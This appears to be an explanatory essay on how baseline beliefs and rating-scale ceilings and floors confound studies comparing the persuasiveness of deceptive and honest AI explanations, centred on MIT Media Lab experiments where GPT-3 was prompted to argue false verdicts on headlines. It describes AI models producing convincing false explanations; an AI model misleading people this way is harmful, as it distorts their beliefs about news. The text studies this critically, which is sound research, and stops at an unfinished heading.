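# Baseline and ceiling confounds in comparing deceptive with honest AI explanations

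## The experiment that found deceptive AI explanations more persuasive

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can judge whether a claim is true and explain their judgment. People who read these explanations often change their beliefs. Some experiments suggest that people change their beliefs more when the AI argues for a falsehood than when it argues for the truth.

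Deceptive and honest explanations are hard to compare because people often lean towards the truth before the AI tells them anything. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a claim that is in fact true. An explanation of why the claim is true can raise that confidence by 20 points at most, while an explanation of why it is false can lower it by as much as 80. The deceptive explanation has four times as much room to change the person's confidence. If an experimenter compares average changes in points, a larger change may be due more to that extra room than to the quality of the argument.

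An honest explanation is an AI explanation that argues that a true claim is true or that a false claim is false. A deceptive explanation argues for the wrong verdict. "Deceptive" implies no motive, so the term applies whether the model made a mistake or was instructed to mislead. A person's starting belief, or baseline, is how strongly they believe the claim before the AI gives its verdict or explanation. The ceiling and the floor are the top and bottom of the rating scale, which cannot record any change beyond them. Room to move is the distance from the starting belief to the end of the scale towards which the AI argues.

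On a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), if someone rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by at most one point, while a deceptive explanation can lower it by up to three. Likewise, if someone rates a false headline 2, an honest explanation can lower the rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can raise it by up to three. The honest explanation has more room to change the rating only when people start on the wrong side of the midpoint.

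A group based at the MIT Media Lab reported an experiment in which deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues described it in a preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), and then published it as *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025) at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

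The group had made a milder claim in an earlier paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022). The researchers showed 14 headlines to 128 people and scored each rating by how close it came to the truth. Honest explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points on true headlines and 17 on false ones. Deceptive explanations lowered it by about 11 points on true headlines and 37 on false ones. The simple averages are nearly equal, although honest explanations had the larger effect on true headlines and deceptive explanations had the larger effect on false ones. However, the group inferred "just as convincing" from the finding that deceptive explanations significantly reduced accuracy, which is evidence that they worked but doesn't test whether they worked as well as honest ones.

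The comparison with honest explanations was also not the headline result of the larger experiment at first. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues included an abstract for the study, under another title, in *mitmedialab/deceptive-AI*, the data and code release that the 2024 preprint cites. In that abstract, they compared deceptive explanations with deceptive labels given without explanations, and did not claim that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. By 2024 they had put that claim in the title.

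### How the experiment worked

Danry and colleagues generated the explanations with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They first gave it 12 sample explanations from LIAR-PLUS, a dataset that pairs 12,836 short statements with passages from the verdicts of PolitiFact, a fact-checking site. Then they gave it a headline and had it complete either "This is TRUE because…" or "This is FALSE because…". The explanation is honest if the prompt labels the headline correctly and deceptive if it doesn't.

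The researchers started with 40 headlines and generated five honest and five deceptive explanations for each. They ranked the explanations automatically, favouring those that were close in meaning to the headline and had few repeated words. Each researcher then independently checked the highest-ranked explanations for accuracy and for logical validity, meaning whether the reasons, if true, would establish the verdict. They dropped explanations that failed the accuracy check, then discarded others at random until the mix of valid and invalid ones was roughly even. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The honest and deceptive texts did not differ significantly in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, although surface measures like these can miss differences in quality.

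One of the true headlines reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. The honest explanation said only that Biden had been in Poland in March. The deceptive explanation claimed that he had never visited troops there, only troops in Germany who might later deploy to Poland. One of the false headlines claimed that Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organisation, had scheduled an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was a short denial that cited the organisation, while the deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

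Danry and colleagues used GPT-3, an old model from the davinci family. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, the company planned to withdraw its older davinci models on 4 January 2024, about seven months before the preprint came out. GPT-3's effect on beliefs is therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do. The experiment matters here for its design, because a five-point scale has the same endpoints whichever model writes the explanations.

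The group used Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, to recruit US citizens who were fluent in English. Each participant saw 20 statements in random order. They rated each statement on a slider from 1 to 5, in steps of 0.1, then read the AI's feedback and could revise their rating. The second slider started at the first rating, so anyone whose opinion hadn't changed could leave it there, giving a change of exactly zero.

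Each participant judged either news headlines or trivia statements, and saw either a bare label ("This is false") or a label with an explanation. Of the 589 people who judged headlines, 289 saw bare labels and 300 saw explanations. Another 610 judged trivia, 311 of them with explanations. The main results in the CHI paper cover only the headlines.

Each participant saw both honest and deceptive explanations, in roughly equal numbers, and learned only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive. A difference between the two therefore cannot come from one group being more gullible than the other, and starting beliefs should be about the same in both conditions. But if people on average rate true headlines above the midpoint, honest explanations have less room to raise those ratings than deceptive ones have to lower them, however well the experimenter balances the conditions.

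### The main comparison

For each person and headline, Danry and colleagues calculated what they call "the absolute difference in rating" before and after the explanation, then compared the averages for honest and deceptive explanations. Deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.40 points more than honest ones on true headlines (p < 0.0001) and by 0.29 points more on false headlines (p = 0.003).

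The regression table in the appendix also gives the averages for honest explanations, which the main text leaves out. Honest explanations changed ratings by 0.54 points on true headlines and 0.39 on false ones. Adding the differences gives about 0.94 and 0.68 for deceptive explanations, so they changed ratings roughly 1.7 times as much as honest ones on both kinds of headline. That ratio is large, but individual answers varied a great deal. Whether the explanation was honest or deceptive accounts for only 4% of the variation in the size of the change on true headlines and 2% on false ones.

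The table that reports these numbers mislabels its two columns. The column headed "News Headlines" covers false news headlines, and the one headed "Trivia Items" covers true news headlines. According to the caption, the analysis includes only news headlines, and the main text gives 0.29 for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones.

The observation counts show that the columns contain headline ratings, not trivia ratings. The columns hold 2,336 and 3,664 observations, and the total of 6,000 is exactly what 300 people rating 20 headlines each would produce. The trivia group with explanations would have produced 6,220 on its own. The split between the columns also matches the share of true headlines, since 17 of the 28 headlines in the preprint's list (61%) are true and 3,664 is 61% of 6,000. The 0.40 is therefore not evidence that deceptive explanations have an advantage on trivia. The papers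 contain no regression that compares belief change after honest and deceptive explanations of trivia.

An absolute difference measures how far a rating moved, regardless of direction. Someone whose trust in a headline falls after reading the AI's case for it counts the same as someone whose trust rises by the same amount. The published coefficients are consistent with this measure. A deceptive explanation of a true headline pushes ratings down, so an analysis of signed changes would have produced a negative coefficient there, but the published one is positive. The coefficients are also consistent with a measure that counts movement towards the AI's verdict as positive and movement away from it as negative. The two measures would give similar results if few people moved against the AI.

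Danry and colleagues mark this comparison as "not preregistered", meaning that they did not commit to the analysis in a dated public plan before seeing the data. The p-values are so small that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, so the missing plan matters more for the choice of measure. They had not committed in advance to using scale points to compare persuasion towards a near end of the scale with persuasion towards a far one, and other reasonable units can give a different answer.

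The title of the CHI version says that deceptive explanations lead people to change their beliefs "more often" than honest ones, but the analysis estimates the average size of the change, not its frequency. An average of 0.94 points could arise because nearly every answer moved by about one point, or because just under half moved by two and the rest did not move. The regression cannot separate these cases. This matters when some answers have less room to move than others, because limited room can make a change smaller without making it less frequent. For example, someone who starts at 4.5 and completely accepts an honest explanation can move only half a point.

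### Explanations and bare labels

The group's preregistered analysis instead tested whether an explanation adds anything to a bare statement that a headline is true or false. It compared the final ratings of the 300 people who saw explanations with those of the 289 who saw only labels. Danry and colleagues report that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines more than deceptive labels did (0.32, p = 0.009) and also lowered belief in true headlines more (−0.72, p = 0.0001).

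Those two coefficients need some unpacking, because neither is the simple gap between an explanation and a label. The regression uses interaction terms, each of which measures how much one difference changes when another condition changes. Adding up the terms gives the average final rating in each condition:

| Headline and AI verdict | Bare label | Label with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, AI correct | 3.62 | 3.77 |
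| True headline, AI wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False headline, AI correct | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, AI wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 |

On false headlines, a wrong label left belief 0.71 points higher than a correct label did. Adding explanations widened that gap to 1.03, and the published 0.32 is the increase. On true headlines, a wrong label left belief 1.01 points lower than a correct one, and explanations widened that gap by 0.40, to 1.41. The −0.72 is the difference between these two changes, −0.40 minus 0.32. The table also shows that adding a deceptive explanation to a deceptive label moved belief about a quarter of a point in the AI's direction, on both true and false headlines.

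A quarter of a point is smaller than the published coefficients suggest, but the comparison behind it avoids a flaw in the honest-versus-deceptive one. A deceptive label and a deceptive explanation of the same headline push beliefs towards the same end of the scale, and random assignment gives the two groups similar starting beliefs, so both have the same room to move. The evidence that GPT-3's reasons made a wrong verdict more persuasive than the verdict alone therefore doesn't depend on how one corrects for unequal room to move. The effect does seem to depend on the material. In the preprint, Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations added no significant effect on trivia, where bare labels already had large effects. They suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and will accept a verdict on it without reasons.

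### How the authors account for the result

Earlier research had linked the wider spread of false news on social media to its novelty and to emotions such as fear, disgust and surprise. Danry and colleagues briefly suggest that similar factors likely explain why deceptive explanations moved people further than honest ones.

The experiment did not test this, since participants did not rate how new or emotive the explanations were. The closest check was the group's comparison of sentiment, which found no significant difference between honest and deceptive texts. With 56 short texts, that is weak evidence, but it does not favour the emotional account. Novelty is more plausible. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that participants judged an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory to offer more new information than one arguing against it. But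 novelty would be an additional cause, and it makes sense to first ask how much of the 0.40 and the 0.29 would appear even if honest and deceptive explanations were equally persuasive.

The CHI paper does discuss a ceiling, but for a different result. After the main task, participants answered three items from the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who do well on it are usually better at telling true news from false, but in this experiment their scores made no significant difference to how they responded to deceptive feedback. Danry and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that reflective people may already be close to their maximum ability to discern the truth, so the AI's explanations would add little. They apply the idea of a ceiling to people's skill but not to the rating scale, where it would bear directly on their main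 comparison.

The paper also comes close to identifying the problem with starting beliefs. Its discussion section recommends that future studies examine how prior beliefs and their strength affect belief change, but the example is someone who cares deeply about an issue such as abortion and so resists persuasion. That is a psychological effect, and it applies to arguments in either direction. The paper's stated limitations concern matters such as the artificial setting and the short time span, and don't include the fact that a rating's starting point on the scale limits how far it can move. The group's summary for the public, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), doesn't mention this either. It repeats that deceptive reasoning can be more persuasive than accurate reasoning and cautions mainly about the online setting and the American sample.

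The omission is a little surprising, because the experiment collected the data needed for a check. For each of the 6,000 answers, the participant first gave a rating before seeing any feedback, and readers can use the published tables to work out roughly how high those ratings were.

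## What people believe before the AI explains anything

Danry and colleagues report the average headline rating after each kind of explanation and the average size of the change, but not the average rating before the AI's feedback. Undoing the change gives that starting rating. The last column below comes from this calculation, not from the papers.

| Headline and explanation | Rating afterwards | Average change | Calculated starting rating |
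|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, honest | 1.61 | 0.39 down | 2.00 |
| False headline, deceptive | 2.64 | 0.68 up | 1.96 |
| True headline, honest | 3.77 | 0.54 up | 3.23 |
| True headline, deceptive | 2.36 | 0.94 down | 3.30 |

Before seeing an explanation, people rated false headlines at about 2.0 and true ones at about 3.3 on average. On the study's slider, 2 meant "Probably False", 4 meant "Probably True", and the midpoint of 3 was unlabelled. The average ratings were on the correct side of the midpoint for both kinds of headline, but only slightly for the true ones.

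### Checking the calculation

For each kind of headline, starting ratings in the honest and deceptive conditions should differ only by chance. The calculated starting ratings differ by 0.04 for false headlines and 0.07 for true ones.

That agreement is informative because the final ratings and the changes come from separate regressions. It also confirms that the table of changes has the wrong column headings. If its first column covered true headlines and its second false ones, as labeled, the two starting ratings would differ by 0.45 for false headlines and by 0.34 for true ones.

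The calculation assumes that all the change was towards the AI's verdict, but the published absolute differences may include some movement away from it. If many people had moved away, the published change would be larger than the net shift towards the AI, and undoing all of it would overcorrect. On false headlines, the starting rating calculated from honest explanations would then be too high and the one from deceptive explanations too low. The two are only 0.04 apart, so few people can have moved away from the AI's verdict, or they moved very little. The same reasoning applies to true headlines. Allowing for chance and rounding, the real average starting ratings are probably within about 0.1 of the calculated ones.

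Participants who saw labels without explanations should have started from similar beliefs, so their ratings offer another check. Their average ratings after correct and wrong labels fall on either side of 2.0 for false headlines and on either side of 3.3 for true ones.

In their supplementary results, Danry and colleagues report that accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after deceptive explanations than with no feedback. But if accuracy means closeness to the correct end of the scale, the changes in the table imply a drop of about 21 points. The 14-point figure comes with an F statistic of −36, which cannot be right because F is a ratio of variances and is never negative. A 14-point drop would also put the starting ratings calculated from deceptive explanations about 0.2 points away from those calculated from honest ones. The regression tables therefore seem more reliable. Danry and colleagues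 have made their data public, so other researchers can settle the question by averaging the first ratings directly.

### The same starting belief but different room to move

From these starting ratings, honest explanations had 1.0 point of room to move ratings of false headlines, and deceptive ones had 3.0. For true headlines, the figures were 1.7 and 2.3. Deceptive explanations had about three times as much room as honest ones on false headlines, but only about a third more on true ones. These averages hold however widely individual ratings varied, because average room depends only on the average rating.

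In the headline study, belief in false headlines started near the floor and belief in true ones near the middle, so honest explanations had the least room to change belief when they debunked false headlines. The opposite would be expected if people recognised most true claims but could only guess about false ones. Belief in true claims would then start near the ceiling and belief in false ones near the middle, leaving honest explanations the least room when they supported true claims. An analyst who checked the headline study only for a ceiling on true headlines would miss most of the problem.

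The choice of headlines may explain this. The false ones included reports that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay and that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Many Americans could dismiss these without having followed the story. The true ones included one saying that the casino owner Sheldon Adelson was preparing to lobby for casinos in Texas, which is plausible but hard to confirm without having read about it. Another true headline, which sounds made up, described rats besieging a Chipotle restaurant in New York and eating the avocados.

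The trivia statements seem to have started at different ratings from the headlines. Danry and colleagues published no table of changes for trivia, so the starting ratings can't be calculated in the same way. But if ratings moved towards the AI's claims on average, they started between the final ratings in the honest and deceptive conditions. That range is 2.27 to 3.47 for false trivia statements and 2.25 to 3.90 for true ones. Even 2.27 is further from the bottom of the scale than the starting rating for false headlines.

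In their earlier experiment with 14 headlines, Danry and colleagues did report accuracy before any explanation, which was 62.7% on false headlines and 53.1% on true ones. If the score is proportional to closeness to the correct end of the scale, the average ratings were about 2.5 for false headlines and 3.1 for true ones on a scale from 1 to 5. As in the larger study, true headlines started higher than false ones and near the middle of the scale, but people were less sure that the false ones were false. The standard deviations were 38 and 36 percentage points, which is very wide for a score from 0 to 100. Many people must have started far from the average, some with almost no room to move in one direction.

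### How well people judge news without help

People in many other studies also lean towards the truth. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles, in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated true and false news. Fact-checkers had debunked most of the false news. The paper used only neutral control conditions, so the ratings show what people believe without an intervention.

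Pfänder and Altay found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They also measured error, the distance between people's ratings and the correct end of the scale. Error was 0.32 standard deviations larger for true news than for false news, so people doubted true news somewhat more than they believed false news. The studies used different scales, so these figures can't be converted into a single distance in points. In the headline study, error was also larger for true headlines, at about 1.7 points compared with 1.0 for false ones.

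Error in this sense is the room an honest explanation has to move someone. Pfänder and Altay illustrate their measures with two imaginary studies, which also show how that room can differ. In study A, people accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news. In study B, they accept 80% of true news and 50% of false news. The gap is 30 percentage points in both studies, so people tell true from false equally well.

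In study A, honest and deceptive explanations can each shift acceptance of true news by up to 50 points. On false news, a deceptive explanation can raise acceptance by up to 80 points, but an honest one can lower it by only 20. In study B, each can shift acceptance of false news by up to 50 points, but on true news a deceptive explanation can lower acceptance by up to 80 points and an honest one can raise it by only 20. In both studies, the maximum shift averaged over true and false news is 65 points for deceptive explanations and 35 for honest ones.

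The same holds in general. Let T be average belief in true claims and F average belief in false claims, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the average room for each kind of explanation is:

- honest: (1 − T + F) / 2
- deceptive: (1 + T − F) / 2

The difference is T − F, which measures how well people already tell true claims from false ones. The better they do this, the more room deceptive explanations have compared with honest ones. People's general tendency to believe or doubt only determines whether the imbalance is mainly on true or false claims.

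In the headline study, T is about 0.57 and F is about 0.25, so it resembles study A. Pfänder and Altay collected 303 results, and in 298 of them people rated true news above false news. If an experimenter had added honest and deceptive explanations to those studies, the deceptive ones would almost always have had more room to change people's ratings.

Starting beliefs also depend on people's politics. Pfänder and Altay found that people were more sceptical of news that went against their politics than of news that suited them, by 0.78 standard deviations, though they were about equally good at telling true from false in both. When news is unwelcome, honest explanations therefore have less room to improve people's judgement of false headlines, which they already doubt, than of true ones. For welcome news, the estimate leans slightly the other way, but not significantly. Most of the headlines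 that Danry and colleagues used were about American politics, so the average starting belief of 3.3 in true headlines may combine people who readily believed a story with people who rejected it.

The choice of headlines also affects the result. Most studies in the meta-analysis took their false news from fact-checking sites. Three papers instead used fresh headlines, collected automatically as news outlets published them and then judged by participants and by fact-checkers or researchers. In these studies, which covered 10,170 Americans, people were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much. With such headlines, honest and deceptive explanations would have more equal room to change beliefs, and the remaining imbalance would fall mainly on true news. Part of the imbalance in a typical experiment therefore comes from how the researchers chose the false headlines, and the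 imbalance may be smaller for the news people see day to day.

### When the wrong explanations are the AI's own mistakes

Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 argue both for and against every headline, so their honest and deceptive explanations covered equally difficult material. Other researchers ask a model for its verdict and treat its mistakes as the deceptive explanations, so the honest and deceptive explanations concern different claims. If the model tends to fail on claims that people also find hard, people will have weaker prior beliefs about the claims it explains wrongly than about those it explains correctly.

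Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, provide the figures needed to examine this. They used 200 claims, half true and half false, that crowdworkers had written from Wikipedia in order to fool other people. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, received ten Wikipedia passages for each claim and explained whether the claim was true. Its verdict was correct for 78% of them. Separate groups of 16 people then judged 20 claims each, with different kinds of help. The researchers split the human accuracy scores according to whether the AI had been right:

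| What people saw | Claims the AI got right | Claims the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| The claim and the Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The claim and the AI's explanation | 87% | 35% |

Without help, people did somewhat better than chance on the claims the AI got right and no better than chance (49%) on those it got wrong. The 49% is imprecise because it comes from only about 70 answers by 16 people, and the 12-point gap between the two groups of claims could be partly luck.

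The people who read the same Wikipedia passages as the AI provide stronger evidence. They scored 25 points lower on the claims that it got wrong. One reason may be missing evidence, which would hinder a person as much as a model. Si and colleagues found that the passages contained all the evidence needed for only 81.5% of the claims.

Unaided people found the claims the AI got wrong harder, so using their accuracy on all claims as the baseline exaggerates the effect of the deceptive (wrong) explanations much more than that of the honest (correct) ones. Accuracy after wrong explanations was 35%, which is 24 points below the 59% that unaided people scored on all claims. But unaided people scored only 49% on the claims the AI got wrong, so the explanations lowered accuracy by 14 points. Correct explanations raised accuracy by 28 points compared with the overall figure and by 26 compared with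 unaided accuracy on the same claims.

When an AI's errors cluster on claims that people also find hard, this affects how far accuracy can fall as well as how strongly people hold their beliefs. Unaided accuracy was 49% on the claims the AI got wrong and 61% on the claims it got right, so a wrong explanation could lower accuracy by at most 49 points on the first group and 61 points on the second. But people who are guessing have little reason to resist a wrong explanation. In written comments, participants in the study by Si and colleagues often said they knew nothing about the topic and would just trust ChatGPT. An AI's natural mistakes can therefore be easy to accept even though they leave less room for accuracy to fall.

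People's initial beliefs can even favour the deceptive side. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions for testing whether models answer truthfully, found that the false answers of early language models often mimicked popular misconceptions. If 70% of people already hold a misconception, a deceptive explanation that argues for it can persuade only the remaining 30%, while an honest explanation could change the minds of 70%. A comparison of raw changes would then favour the honest explanation. Models can also fail on questions that most people find easy. A wrong explanation then has more people to mislead, but their beliefs are firmer. Overall human accuracy cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers who rely on an AI's natural errors need to measure people's unaided accuracy separately on the questions the AI got wrong.

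## How a rating scale with fixed ends distorts the comparison

The extra room on the scale favours deceptive explanations only if the size of a change in rating depends on the distance from the end. It may do so because beliefs shift in smaller steps as they approach certainty, because the scale cuts a change short, or because random error pushes ratings back from the end. If a weak argument would move someone who is 80% sure of a claim by 2 points in either direction, the ends of the scale make no difference.

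### Compression: smaller steps near certainty

Compression means that an argument of fixed strength changes a belief less when the belief is already close to the end that the argument favours. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the belief as a proportion, this multiplication becomes addition, so the same evidence moves an ideal Bayesian the same distance on that scale from any starting belief.

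A push of one unit on this scale multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.718. Starting from 80%, it has these effects:

- upwards: 4 × 2.718 = 10.87, and 10.87 / 11.87 = 91.6%, a gain of 11.6 points
- downwards: 4 / 2.718 = 1.47, and 1.47 / 2.47 = 59.5%, a loss of 20.5 points

The two arguments are equally strong, but the deceptive one appears almost 1.8 times as persuasive. When belief starts at 55% (odds of 1.22 to 1), arguments of the same strength raise it to 76.9% or lower it to 31.0%. These changes are nearly equal, at 21.9 and 24.0 percentage points. The table shows other starting beliefs and argument strengths.

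| Starting belief in a true claim | Push (log-odds) | Honest explanation | Deceptive explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | +21.9 | −24.0 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 0.5 | +6.8 | −9.2 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 1 | +11.6 | −20.5 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 2 | +16.7 | −44.9 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 1 | +3.1 | −7.5 | 2.4 |

When people start at 80%, the deceptive explanation has four times as much room to move ratings as the honest one. But the ratio of the changes is close to one for weak arguments and approaches four only when the arguments are overwhelming, so the ratio of room overstates how much compression favours the deceptive side. For a push of one unit, the gap in points between the two changes is widest when people start at about 80%. Unlike the ratio, the gap narrows again near certainty because both changes become small.

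The average starting belief is enough to calculate the average room but not the compression. Suppose half of a group is 95% sure of a true claim and the other half is 65% sure, for an average of 80%. A one-unit push upward raises the group's average by 10.8 points, and a one-unit push downward lowers it by 16.0, a ratio of 1.5. If everyone had started at 80%, the ratio would have been 1.8. A calculation from averages alone can be substantially wrong when opinions are widely spread.

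This assumes that people change their minds in equal steps of log-odds. Real people are not ideal Bayesians, and someone who chooses 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 may not mean a probability of 75%. But any scale is likely to compress changes in belief near its ends somewhat if the last step to complete certainty takes more evidence than a step in the middle.

### Clipping: changes that the scale cannot record

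Clipping occurs when an opinion shifts but the rating is already at the end of the scale. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) distinguishes clipping from compression using measurement theory, the study of how numbers can represent quantities. Its example of a compressed scale is velocity in relativistic physics, where combining two speeds below the speed of light always gives a speed that is still below it, though it may be very close. On a clipped scale, two amounts below the maximum can add up to the maximum, and the scale does not record any excess.

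Suppose 100 people rate their belief in a true claim from 1 to 5. Twenty start at 5 and the other eighty at 3.5. An honest explanation strengthens everyone's belief by the equivalent of half a point, and a deceptive one weakens it by the same amount. The honest explanation raises eighty ratings by 0.5 but can't raise the twenty already at 5, so the average change is 0.4. The deceptive explanation lowers all hundred ratings by 0.5, so it appears 25% more persuasive, although both explanations had the same effect on what people think.

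Clipping can also reduce the measured effect of a deceptive explanation. Some people who choose 5 may be so certain that they would have chosen 6 on a longer scale, and they will still choose 5 if a deceptive explanation weakens their conviction by half a point. If all twenty are that certain, both explanations produce an average change of 0.4 and the false advantage disappears. The gap in this example can therefore be anything from zero to 0.1 points, depending on opinions that the scale doesn't record.

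Clipping and compression also leave different patterns in the data. Clipping makes changes less frequent. In the example, the honest explanation changes only 80% of the ratings, while the deceptive one changes all of them. Compression on a fine-grained scale makes changes smaller but no less frequent. An experimenter with the individual ratings can tell the two apart by counting the people who start at the end of the scale and comparing how often and how far ratings change.

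### Random error and regression to the mean

People who answer the same question twice may choose 3.7 and then 3.9 through random error, without having changed their minds. In the middle of the scale, these errors go both ways and cancel out on average. At the top, ratings can't go any higher, so only downward errors remain. If the claim is true, a downward error looks like agreement with a deceptive explanation or resistance to an honest one.

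The next table shows how this affects two measures. Raw change is the later rating minus the earlier one, counted as positive when the rating moves towards the AI's verdict. Absolute change, which Danry and colleagues describe, is the size of the difference, regardless of direction. In the table, the claim is true, the first rating is exact, and the second is half a point too high or too low, with equal probability. The real shift in opinion is the same for both explanations.

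| First rating | Real shift | Raw change, honest | Raw change, deceptive | Absolute change, honest | Absolute change, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Even if nobody changes their mind, people who start at 5 show a raw change of 0.25 points towards the deceptive explanation and 0.25 away from the honest one. If a fifth of participants start at 5 and the rest start well inside the scale, error alone gives deceptive explanations an advantage of 0.1 points in the overall average.

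Absolute change has a different weakness, because errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. At the midpoint it shows half a point of "persuasion" when there is none. It also shows 0.5 when opinions really shift by 0.3, since half the ratings then move 0.8 in one direction and the other half move 0.2 in the other. Real errors vary in size, so a real shift would still show up, but it would look smaller relative to the total. In the middle of the scale, absolute change can hide a real difference between honest and deceptive explanations and exaggerate how persuasive both are.

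The drift away from the end of the scale may not show up in a whole sample's average, because first ratings contain errors too. Suppose everyone's real opinion is 5, the top of the scale, and each rating is equally likely to be half a point too high or too low. Ratings can't go above 5, so half the people answer 5 and half answer 4.5 each time, and the average stays at 4.75. But the people who first answered 5 fall by 0.25 on average, and those who first answered 4.5 rise by 0.25. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with an unusually high or low first score to score closer to the average the second time.

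Regression to the mean can mislead analysts who try to correct for starting beliefs. If they keep only the people who were initially sure of a true claim, the group's average belief will probably fall even if the AI has no influence. That fall makes a deceptive explanation look more effective and an honest one less effective. A control condition in which people rate the claim twice without the AI's persuasion would reveal the fall.

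Danry and colleagues limited this kind of error by presetting the second slider to each person's first answer, so people who were not persuaded didn't have to reproduce a number like 3.7 from memory. Random error could occur only when someone moved the slider, and then it would mostly make a real change a little larger or smaller. The preset seems to have worked, because the calculated starting ratings would agree less closely if the absolute changes contained much random movement. A preset slider may also encourage people to stay near their first answer, but that should affect ratings for both kinds of explanation.

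### Differences that depend on the choice of scale

The choice of scale can affect the comparison even without ceilings or floors. A deceptive advantage is an interaction, because the effect of reading an explanation depends on whether it is honest or deceptive. Some interactions appear or vanish when an analyst switches to another scale that ranks the answers in the same order.

If people believe a true claim at 80% before reading an explanation, they agree 80% with the honest verdict and 20% with the deceptive one. If each explanation then raises agreement with its verdict by one unit of log-odds, agreement rises to 91.6% for the honest verdict and 40.5% for the deceptive one. The deceptive explanation gains more in percentage points (20.5 versus 11.6), although there is no interaction in log-odds.

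Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described this problem in memory research. He imagined an experiment in which recall drops more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. A researcher would probably conclude that people forget faster in that condition. But the proportion of correct answers is only an indicator of the information left in memory, and researchers rarely know the curve that relates the two. Loftus drew four possible curves for the same data. Two implied faster forgetting in that condition, one implied equal rates, and one implied slower forgetting.

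Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the same point with a 100 km car journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though no ceiling is involved. They call an interaction removable if some order-preserving transformation of the scale can eliminate it. In the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 significant interactions between two conditions with two levels each, and classified only four as clearly nonremovable.

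An interaction remains under every order-preserving transformation of the scale if the lines on its graph cross. Suppose an honest explanation raises agreement from 80% to 85%, while a deceptive one raises it from 20% to 90%. The deceptive change includes the whole range from 80% to 85%, so it is larger however the analyst stretches or compresses the scale. A deceptive advantage also remains if deceptive explanations move people towards the AI's verdict while honest ones move them away from it. In the usual case, people start and end nearer to the honest verdict, so the lines don't cross.

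Researchers who know something about the shape of the scale can interpret some interactions that don't cross, but not this one. Loftus showed that if a scale flattens only towards the top, researchers can still interpret lines that spread apart as they rise, but not lines that converge. In the 80% example, the gap in agreement narrows from 60 points to about 51, so the lines converge. If the scale flattens at both ends, as the log-odds curve does, only crossing interactions are safe to interpret.

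A design with two factors with two levels each yields two main effects and an interaction. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) argues that the smallest of these three effects is always uninterpretable. In the 80% example, the smallest is the interaction, which is the supposed deceptive advantage.

The comparison is much safer if people agree equally with both verdicts at the start. The explanation that leaves agreement higher has then raised it more on every order-preserving scale, which is the reason to match starting beliefs in an experiment. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable" because the result depends on the starting points really being equal. A nonsignificant difference between the starting points does not prove that they are equal, particularly near a ceiling or floor, where small differences are hard to detect.

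Changing the scale can reverse an interaction as well as remove it. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) simulate a mentoring programme designed to stop employees from quitting. Mentoring cuts the probability of quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The on-site effect is larger in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but the remote effect is more than twice as large in log-odds. Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible this year should use percentage points. A company that wants to plan for different conditions should use log-odds, because it needs to know where mentoring does more to reduce the underlying inclination to quit.

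The choice is similar for AI explanations. If the concern is how much belief in a true claim falls, a drop of 20.5 points does more harm than a rise of 11.6 points does good. But these numbers don't show whether arguments for falsehoods are more persuasive, because equally strong arguments may have produced both changes. Rohrer and Arslan treat ceilings and floors as a simpler case, however. When opinions vary beyond the end of a scale, the scale is a flawed measure, and the analysis should account for this whichever choice is made.

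### How often ceilings and floors produce false results

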